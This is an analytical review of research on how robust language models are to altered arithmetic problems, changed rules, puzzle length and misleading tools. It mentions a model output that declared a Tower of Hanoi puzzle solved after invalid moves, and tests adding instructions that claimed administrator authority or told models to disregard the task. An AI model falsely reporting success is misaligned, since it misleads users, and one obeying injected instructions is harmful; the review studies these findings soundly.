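Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote distractions that are harder to ignore. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that a single clause of this kind cut accuracy by up to 65%. Nearly every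 number in a school problem matters, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the five small kiwis do too. Testing people on the same problems would show how many make this mistake.

### How much of the drop was chance

New names and numbers lowered scores much less than misleading clauses did. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to about 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also generated 50 sets of 100 problems from the templates, and Gemma's best and worst scores on these sets were more than 12 points apart. They took such results as evidence that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

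Chance could explain most of that spread. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some problems are much easier for the model than others, but a gap of 12 points is still weak evidence of anything beyond luck.

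The fall from 87% to 79% could also be due to chance, because with only 100 original problems, the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from about 79% to 92%. Most of the other models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested also did worse on the variants, which makes pure chance less likely. But all the models were tested on the same problems, so if the new numbers happened to make the arithmetic harder, every model would lose points. A related objection, raised in *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025), is that GSM-Symbolic changes several things at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a drop.

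Models might also have done well on the original GSM8K problems because they had seen them in training. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) with GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of similar difficulty written by people. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and in several families models of almost every size did worse. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The leading models of the time dropped very little.

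### Newer models on the same templates

Kirtane and colleagues ran 21 newer open models on GSM-Symbolic, including its harder versions, which add one or two reasoning steps to each problem. The Qwen3 family gives the clearest comparison of model sizes.

| Qwen3 model | GSM8K | New names and numbers | One extra step | Two extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 75.0% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 33.4% |
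| 1.7B | 89.8% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 71.1% |
| 4B | 95.0% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| 8B | 94.7% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 87.9% |
| 14B | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.9% | 89.4% |

The drop in score from new names and numbers hardly changes with model size. It is 2.9 points for the smallest model and 2.4 for the largest, which has about 20 times as many parameters. A gap this steady may come from the choice of problems. The GSM8K scores cover the whole test set, while the templates come from only 100 of its problems, which may be slightly harder than average.

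Size made much more difference when the problems got longer. Adding two steps lowered the smallest model's score by another 39 points but the largest model's by only 5. Post-training can have a similar effect without making the model larger. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-mini-reasoning both have 3.8 billion parameters. On problems with two extra steps, Phi-4-mini scored 64% and the version trained for reasoning scored 85%.

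Xu and colleagues tested newer closed models on questions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence together. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 97% to 80%, GPT-5 from 97% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 98% to 93%. New names alone lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than 2 points. Xu and colleagues turned thinking off where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere, so scores might fall less in normal use.

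These losses could have causes other than memorisation of the original problems. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the errors that Gemini 2.5 Flash made on English problems with new numbers. It found a calculation mistake in 15% of the answers, a mistake in logic in 5%, and a misunderstanding of the language in 1%. Gemini had evidently understood most of the problems it got wrong but miscalculated the answers. The new numbers may have made the sums harder, but the researchers collected no human scores that would show whether they did. A model that writes a short program to do the arithmetic would avoid many of these calculation mistakes.

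Golsefid's experiment points to other weaknesses. It expanded the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems into 4,473 tests for four models: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the open Phi-4-mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typos and odd formatting well. However, all four did badly when the problem had an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They also did badly when added instructions contradicted the task. This second result is weaker evidence about arithmetic, because some of the instructions told the model to disregard the problem or were presented as coming from an administrator, and a model that obeyed them might still have been able to solve the problem.

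### Larger and smaller models from one family

Xu and colleagues report that the drop in score grows with size in Gemma 3 and shrinks with size in GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. Their detailed scores support the claim about GPT-OSS but not the one about Gemma 3. Gemma 3's average score over nine languages, with all three changes, fell by 16.8 points at 4 billion parameters, 16.9 at 12 billion and 17.0 at 27 billion. As a share of the original score, the loss shrank from 34% in the smallest model to 24% in the largest.

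The flat average also hides two opposite trends. The table separates languages with plenty of training text (English, Chinese, French and Japanese) from those with little (Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi).

| Model | Languages with much text | Points lost | Languages with little text | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% → 53% | 25.1 | 26% → 16% | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% → 67% | 20.8 | 49% → 35% | 13.7 |
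| Gemma 3 27B | 89% → 71% | 18.6 | 57% → 42% | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 89% → 79% | 10.5 | 49% → 31% | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92% → 86% | 5.5 | 69% → 58% | 11.2 |

In the languages where Gemma performs well, larger models lost less accuracy. In the other languages the loss grew with model size, largely because the smaller models had little accuracy to lose. The 4B model, for example, solved only 4% of the original problems in Twi.

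Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B had the same original score in the first group of languages, but Gemma lost 19 points and GPT-OSS lost 11. Parameter count cannot explain the difference, because Gemma is the larger model and lost more. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, and Xu and colleagues could reduce its thinking but not turn it off.

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, changed the wording of GSM8K problems in 13 ways, with about 100 altered problems for each, and tested Llama 3.1 at three sizes. The table gives the percentage of problems on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

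| Change | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Active to passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Synonyms and similar substitutions | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

The 70B model was clearly steadier than the 8B model, but the 405B model was no steadier than the 70B. Part of the improvement from 8B to 70B probably comes from higher overall accuracy. If errors were random, a model that is right 80% of the time would switch between right and wrong on 32% of the problems, while one that is right 95% of the time would switch on about 10%.

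The larger models coped better even with synonyms and casual style, which go deeper than spelling, although Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that size helps only with superficial changes. The exception is negation, which is a different kind of test. Unlike the other changes, adding "not" to a problem can alter the answer, so the model has to notice the word and solve a new problem. With about 100 problems, the fall from 22% to 17% could easily be due to chance.

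Reasoning models did better with negation in arithmetic. GPT-5 switched on 7% of the negated problems and DeepSeek-R1 on 9%, compared with 15% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The advantage disappeared when Otmakhova and colleagues negated parts of instructions such as "use two bullet points", with GPT-5 switching on 23% of the items and GPT-4o on 24%.

The misspelling result seems more favorable to scaling than that of Romanou and colleagues, who found that typos and spacing changes still lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by about 7 points. But they counted the worst of several rewordings and used multiple-choice exams.

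### Harder problems in a new setting

Kirtane and colleagues kept the numbers and the answers fixed and rewrote everything else. They chose 130 high-school competition problems, rewrote each one four times, and tested 34 models. GPT-5 lost 0.8 points on the rewritten problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2, while most of the open models lost between 1 and 6 points.

They conclude that robustness improves with size up to about 30 billion parameters and changes little after that. The evidence for this plateau is weak, because only one of the open models has more than 33 billion parameters. Below that size, the effect of size varies by model family. Three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 lost 9.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.0 at 7 billion and 1.1 at 32 billion. Qwen3 showed no trend, as the 4B model lost 5.2 points, the 8B model gained 1.8 and the 32B model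 lost 4.4. An original score of 85% on 130 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so many of these differences may be noise.

One example in *MathRobust-LV* also shows how easily a rewording can change the answer. In the original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and they earn money for each dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same whether Denali took on 4*x* additional dogs or took over *x* of Nate's. Setting (16 + 4*x*)/12 equal to (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*) gives *x* = 5.

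In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the question is about the ratio of her first editions to his signed copies. In the second possibility, Bob gives her y signed copies. Unless those copies are also first editions, she still has 16 first editions. The equation becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), which gives 8, but the official answer is still 5.

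Kirtane and colleagues chose this style of rewriting after a trial on a single problem, apparently this one. With the problem rewritten this way, OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 100% to 0% and GPT-4o from 100% to 20%. Both models stayed at 100% when the story changed from dogs to just one kind of book. The models that fell may have lost marks for reading the rewritten question carefully. A few flawed variants would be enough to produce drops as large as those most models showed.

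### Do larger models lose more on MMLU?

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide the strongest evidence in these experiments against the idea that scaling makes models robust. Kostić and colleagues used a language model to replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and tested 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. Larger models tended to lose more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop in score. The researchers conclude that larger models are less robust on this test.

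This could be another floor effect, because guessing gives 25% on MMLU. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost only 0.9 points. The last column of the table therefore gives each model's loss as a share of its original score above 25%.

| Family | Parameters | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B → 4B → 12B → 27B | 39% → 57% → 71% → 77% | 2.7 → 5.7 → 8.7 → 9.5 | 20% → 18% → 19% → 18% |
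| Llama 3 | 3B → 8B → 70B | 58% → 63% → 80% | 7.0 → 8.1 → 9.3 | 21% → 21% → 17% |
| Mistral | 8B → 24B → 123B | 62% → 77% → 80% | 7.6 → 9.3 → 9.4 | 21% → 18% → 17% |
| Qwen3 | 4B → 30B → 235B | 66% → 77% → 86% | 9.7 → 8.4 → 9.4 | 24% → 16% → 16% |
| GPT-OSS | 20B → 120B | 81% → 86% | 9.6 → 9.7 | 17% → 16% |

On this measure, the larger models are no longer more fragile. As model size increases, the share lost stays roughly the same in Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS and falls somewhat in the other three families. The apparent evidence against scaling therefore comes mostly from small models that answered few questions correctly to begin with. The larger models still lost a good deal, and their errors rose by a larger factor, 1.6 in Qwen3 235B compared with 1.3 in Qwen3 4B.

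Some of the remaining loss may come from questions that the new wording spoiled. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option was "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the altered version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the name could easily miss it. If the synonyms spoil a fixed share of the questions, every model will lose about that share of its original correct answers, which is close to what the table shows. Kostić and colleagues report no human scores on the altered questions, so we can't tell how many the synonyms spoiled.

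Their results on SQuAD, a reading test, fit this explanation. Each SQuAD answer is a phrase in a passage, and the researchers told the model that made the changes to leave that phrase alone. Larger models tended to lose less on SQuAD (correlation −0.47) and on a set of open-ended clinical questions (−0.67).

### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

If a model makes a mistake early in its chain of thought, it has to correct the mistake or carry it through to the answer. To test this, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, planted errors in the opening steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked 13 models to finish the solutions. For example, one solution multiplies 9 groups by 4 players and gets 15.

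Nearly all the models solved more than 90% of the problems when given a correct opening. Among Mistral's models, a planted miscalculation lowered the score of Ministral 3B by 58 points, Ministral 8B by 29 and Mistral Large, which has 675 billion parameters, by 8. This trend is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 problems. The larger models were also better at filling in missing steps. Leaving some out lowered the three models' scores by 15, 10 and 0 points, respectively.

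The written answers show how some models recover from a planted error. In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons, and the planted step gives the total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini took half of 54 and answered 27. Gemini 3 Flash, given a similar error, identified it as a typo and recalculated.

Aravindan and Kejriwal also estimate how much robustness improves with size across all 13 models. They measure robustness as accuracy with the planted change divided by accuracy without it. For miscalculations, the ratio rises by 0.19 with each tenfold increase in size. For a change of units, such as writing 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes, it rises by only 0.07.

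These slopes are less reliable than the Mistral comparison because they depend on guessed sizes for the five closed models. Aravindan and Kejriwal assume, for instance, that Claude Haiku 4.5 has 500 billion parameters and GPT-5.2 has 2 trillion. They argue that imprecision matters little on a logarithmic scale, but a tenfold overestimate still moves a model as far along that scale as going from 8 to 80 billion parameters.

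The small improvement with changed units may also be partly due to the marking. Some problems ask only how long something will take, so an answer in seconds could be right even if the official answer is in minutes, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge. Mistral's losses on these items did shrink with model size, from 33 points for the smallest model to 6 for the next and 1 for the largest.

### Tools that fail or mislead

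Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs (tools). A robust agent should choose the right tool despite a typo in the request, and cope when a tool fails. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of change, many copied from faults that software developers had reported.

The table shows the points lost as models grow. MUA-RL and LoopTool are versions of Qwen3 that other researchers trained further to use tools.

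| Change | Qwen3, 8B → 14B → 32B | MUA-RL, 8B → 14B → 32B | LoopTool, 8B → 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and paraphrases | 2 → 4 → 2 | 2 → 1 → 3 | 5 → 3 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 17 → 14 → 10 | 16 → 9 → gain of 1 | 17 → 12 |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 41 → 46 → 37 | 40 → 33 → 40 | 43 → 51 |
| First call to the tool fails | 29 → 25 → 38 | 23 → 20 → 22 | 30 → 40 |

Typos and paraphrases did little harm at any size. Larger models were less confused by extra tools, but they showed no consistent improvement when names were misleading or a tool failed. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so most of the differences between sizes are uncertain, but the losses themselves are much too large to be due to chance. LoopTool 32B had more to lose than the 8B version because it started from a higher score, but with misleading names it was no more accurate (27%,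 compared with 29%).

Misleading names often suggested that the wrong tool was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost. The failed calls are harder to interpret. The first call returned a message such as "timed out" or "access denied", and a model earned credit only if it then made the correct call. A cautious agent that was denied access might sensibly stop and ask the user what to do, so the score partly measures persistence.

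Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the training instead of the size. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on altered tasks. Misleading names lowered its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 45 for a model of the same size trained on unaltered tasks. Failed calls lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with 32 for the other model, although its training included no failed calls. Both models scored about 64% on unaltered tasks. Going from Qwen3 8B to Qwen3 32B reduced the drop from misleading names by only 4 points and increased the drop from failed calls by 8.

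## Familiar tasks under changed rules and at greater length

The same method still solves a problem when only its numbers or wording change. But if the rules change, a model that applies its usual method gets the wrong answer, and if the task gets longer, the model has more chances to make a mistake.

### Adding in base 9

In base 10, the 4 in 47 stands for four tens. In base 9, it stands for four nines, and the digits run only from 0 to 8. When 47 and 25 are added in base 9, the right-hand column comes to twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so its digit is 3 and 1 carries to the next column. The left-hand column is 4 + 2 + 1, or 7. The answer is 73, whereas in base 10 it would be 72. The method is the same one children learn at school, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

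In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 "counterfactual tasks" on this principle. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, but one that has mostly memorised base-10 sums should do much worse in base 9. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
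|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% |

GPT-4 mostly understood the instruction. When Wu and colleagues asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, it was right 90% of the time.

Bases 8 and 9 are about equally difficult, but base 8 is more common in text because programmers use it. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, a single worked example raised its score from 60% to 97% in base 8, but only from 39% to 48% in base 9. Familiarity with base 8 explains this difference better than difficulty does.

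Wu and colleagues also see a sign of memorisation in the results for longer numbers. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's step-by-step score from 98% to 83% in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. This evidence is weaker. If a four-digit sum is like two independent two-digit sums, a model that gets 39% of the short ones right should get 0.39², or 15%, of the long ones right, which is what GPT-4 scored. In bases 11 and 16, however, its scores fell much further than this calculation predicts.

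The other tasks showed similar losses. In one, GPT-4 had to work out the output of short programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Its step-by-step accuracy was 74% in ordinary Python and 25% in the invented version. Wu and colleagues did not test people. They expect people would also be slower and less accurate under new rules, but would mostly succeed given enough time.

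All four models in the study were closed and of unknown size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of scale. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on base-9 sums (23% against 7% when answering directly), although both scored 100% in base 10. In the PaLM experiment with swapped labels, only the larger models followed the new rule. But Wu and colleagues cite other tasks that contradict familiar text, on which models trained with more compute did worse. Size seems to help with changed rules on some tasks but not others.

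Later reasoning models can still struggle with arithmetic in an unusual base. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on adding long numbers, and all three did worse in binary than in decimal. Binary is a familiar system, but models see far more decimal sums.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved letter puzzles about as well as college students. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

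Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave similar puzzles to people and to three GPT models, but with a shuffled alphabet printed above each puzzle. Suppose the alphabet begins d, k, a, t, m. If "d k a" changes to "d k t", then "k a t" should change to "k a m". The models' scores fell sharply, but people still did well, so the new versions were not simply too hard or too confusing. Most of the experiments with altered arithmetic problems did not test people for comparison.

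Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also test counting. To find the letter after "t", a model has to locate "t" in an unfamiliar list and count the right number of places along it, and language models can be bad at this for reasons unrelated to analogy. Webb's team tested a later version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, and it solved the puzzles about as well as people did.

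The reply shows that GPT-4 could often work out the rule, so its earlier failures are weak evidence that it cannot reason by analogy. But Lewis and Mitchell's original criticism was about robustness, and they were right. Without a program to do the counting, the models could not reliably apply a familiar rule to a new alphabet, even when given the alphabet. The improvement came from a tool, so it is not evidence of what a larger model would do without one.

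### How the Tower of Hanoi grows

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

The largest disc can move only when nothing is on top of it and its destination is empty, so all the other discs must be on the remaining peg. To solve the puzzle with n discs, the player therefore has to move n − 1 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

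M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1.

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, always one less than a power of two. If M(n − 1) is 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, then M(n) is 2(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving the puzzle is then p raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move | 0.01% error per move |
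|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model with a constant error rate of 0.1% per move would usually solve the puzzle with eight discs and almost never with twelve, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. Cutting that error rate to a tenth would let the model handle solutions ten times as long, which adds only about three discs. A chart of accuracy against the number of discs will therefore make a constant error rate look like a sudden collapse and a large improvement look small.

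### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, which came from Apple like GSM-Symbolic, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

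Two of the comparisons isolate the effect of thinking fairly well, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on harder puzzles and moved the collapse in accuracy to larger ones, but both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest.

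On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect at five discs, which takes 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. The models also wrote less as they neared collapse, although they were far below the token limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the full solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, performance still collapsed at about the same number of discs.

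A constant error rate per move doesn't fit these results. At a constant rate, if Claude solved 95% of the five-disc puzzles, it would solve about 66% of the eight-disc ones, well above its accuracy after the collapse. The mistakes also came earlier than a constant rate would predict. With eight discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, only slightly beyond the length of the five-disc solution, which Claude nearly always completed. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but fewer than 50 with twelve. So something about the larger puzzles made even the early moves less reliable.

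### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the harshest early reply. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment. One of its two main objections is plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the original experiment counted these impossible puzzles as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those puzzles, but they point out that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

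Lawsen also objects that the solutions are too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit rules out 13 discs. But an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one case reported online, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

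Stopping early may explain some of the failures at large sizes, but it does not explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found long before the end of the solutions. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B on a seven-disc puzzle. The model's first 22 moves were correct. It then tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3 and continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps. At move 63 its output declared the puzzle solved, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves.

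Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. There were few trials, and textbooks print this program so often that a model could reproduce it from memory. Still, the result suggests that the models knew the method, which agrees with what Shojaee and colleagues found when they supplied it. The models mainly had trouble carrying it out. Unlike Lawsen, Shojaee and colleagues count reliable execution as part of reasoning.

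Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight discs, so output length cannot fully explain the failures. However, this version adds another difficulty, because the model has to work out where it is in the plan at every request. When two copies of Gemini took turns and discussed the moves, they did worse and struggled with as few as four discs. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

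In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which most of the models in the Apple experiment had begun to fail. The hardest cases for it were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have few valid solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. A long solution that repeats a simple pattern can be easier to find than a short one that requires a search.

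In a later rerun, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking varied by puzzle. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely on the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, including GPT-5 Pro, which was far ahead on logic puzzles.

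Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden collapse shows that a model relies on surface patterns, because a model with a genuine method would get worse gradually. But the table of error rates above shows that a model that follows a correct method with occasional slips also collapses suddenly when each level doubles the length. They also conclude that larger models are not enough to make reasoning robust, but they compare models from different companies, so their results cannot isolate the effect of size. They set the token limits high enough to avoid cutting off answers on the easier levels and did not raise them for the harder ones, so some failures on the harder levels may be unfinished answers.

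### Slips that build up

Raju and Netrapalli repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment in a form that requires no planning. The model had to list the first c moves for ten discs, and the prompt gave a simple rule for which disc to move at each step. They also numbered the discs in a random order so a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still fell steeply as c grew.

They explain the fall as noise in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Small errors add up over a long text, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. These errors push in the same direction, so they are not independent from one move to the next. In a simple case of their formula, the chance of getting all c moves right is

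accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is above 99.9% for 31 moves, 46% for 127 moves and 14% for 255. A constant error rate that also gave 46% at 127 moves would give only 83% at 31. The formula therefore produces what Shojaee and colleagues observed, near-perfect scores on short puzzles followed by a steep drop, without any change in how the model reasons.

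The full formula has two adjustable numbers, and it fitted most of the 200,000 answers that Raju and Netrapalli collected on eight tasks. This supports their explanation only modestly, because many curves that start near 100% and then drop would fit about as well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made the model follow a single method, the formula fitted. The formula also doesn't explain why Claude's first mistake came earlier with twelve discs than with ten.

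If slips are the main problem, a larger model that makes fewer of them should be able to complete longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common words with a number for each. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

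They measure how many steps a model can complete with at least a 50% chance of making no mistakes. If the accuracy per step is a constant p, this number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 steps for p = 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

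The models came from two open families, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. This is the best evidence in these experiments that size itself helps with longer tasks, because each comparison stays within one family and the models didn't have to work out a plan. Larger Qwen3 models also lost far fewer points on the arithmetic templates when problems had extra steps. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

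Part of the reason is that accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to include more or fewer wrong totals, and found that models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Larger models did better on the task but were no less prone to this effect. Reasoning models were largely free of it, and thinking also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

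### New combinations of familiar parts

Perhaps the strongest experimental case for scale comes from networks trained from scratch, where researchers control all the training data. In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug (2025) asked whether an ordinary network can learn the parts of a task and then combine them in new ways. For example, a robot that has learned to "turn left and jump" and "turn right and run" should also be able to "turn left and run". They found that more training data and a larger network were enough to produce this ability.

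The main condition is that the training data must cover enough of the possible tasks. In the robot example, two commands are too few because running always goes with turning right, so the data don't show which word causes which action. The robot needs to see each part in several combinations. With enough coverage, the result held for several ways of describing the task to the network.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. But Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The proof establishes that a suitable network exists, and training found one in their experiments. In the networks that succeeded, the researchers could recover the separate parts of the task from the internal activity with a simple linear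 calculation.

This is good evidence against the view that ordinary networks can never generalise in this way, but weaker evidence about the failures of large language models. Every part of the test tasks had appeared in training, whereas a new rule may require a part the model has never learned. Developers also cannot easily check whether text from the internet covers the combinations that matter.

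### The cost of deeper reasoning

A longer chain of reasoning is also a new combination of familiar steps, and training can extend the chains a model can follow. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on artificial logic problems. A short problem might give the premises that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that all vertebrates with fur are mammals, and that no mammal is a bird. The model has to pick the conclusion that follows, here that Alice is not a bird. Wang and colleagues could set the depth of the proof and the kinds of logic it used, from simple "if–then" rules to rules with "and", "not", "or" and "for all".

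The number of training steps a model needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with proof depth as a power law, T ∝ D^γ, where T is the number of steps and D is the depth. The exponent γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore takes about twice as many steps with the simplest logic and about six times as many with the richest. If the trend continues that far, making proofs ten times as deep would take about 11 times as many steps with the simplest logic and 400 times as many with the richest. Total computation probably rises faster than the number of steps, because deeper problems need longer answers, which take more computation per step.

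Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long reasoning problems are not built into the design of these models. The smooth power law supports this over the depths they tested, since a hard limit would have appeared as a depth that the models could not learn with any amount of training. But the experiment measures how much training a model needs to learn each depth, which gives little reason to expect it to handle proofs much deeper than those it trained on. They also cite work in which reasoning models did well on graph problems up to a certain depth and then failed abruptly.

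The content of the training mattered as well as the amount. Training on the richest logic raised the average score on eight other mathematics and reasoning tests by up to 10.66 points, and scores kept rising as training went on. With simpler logic, the gains levelled off early.

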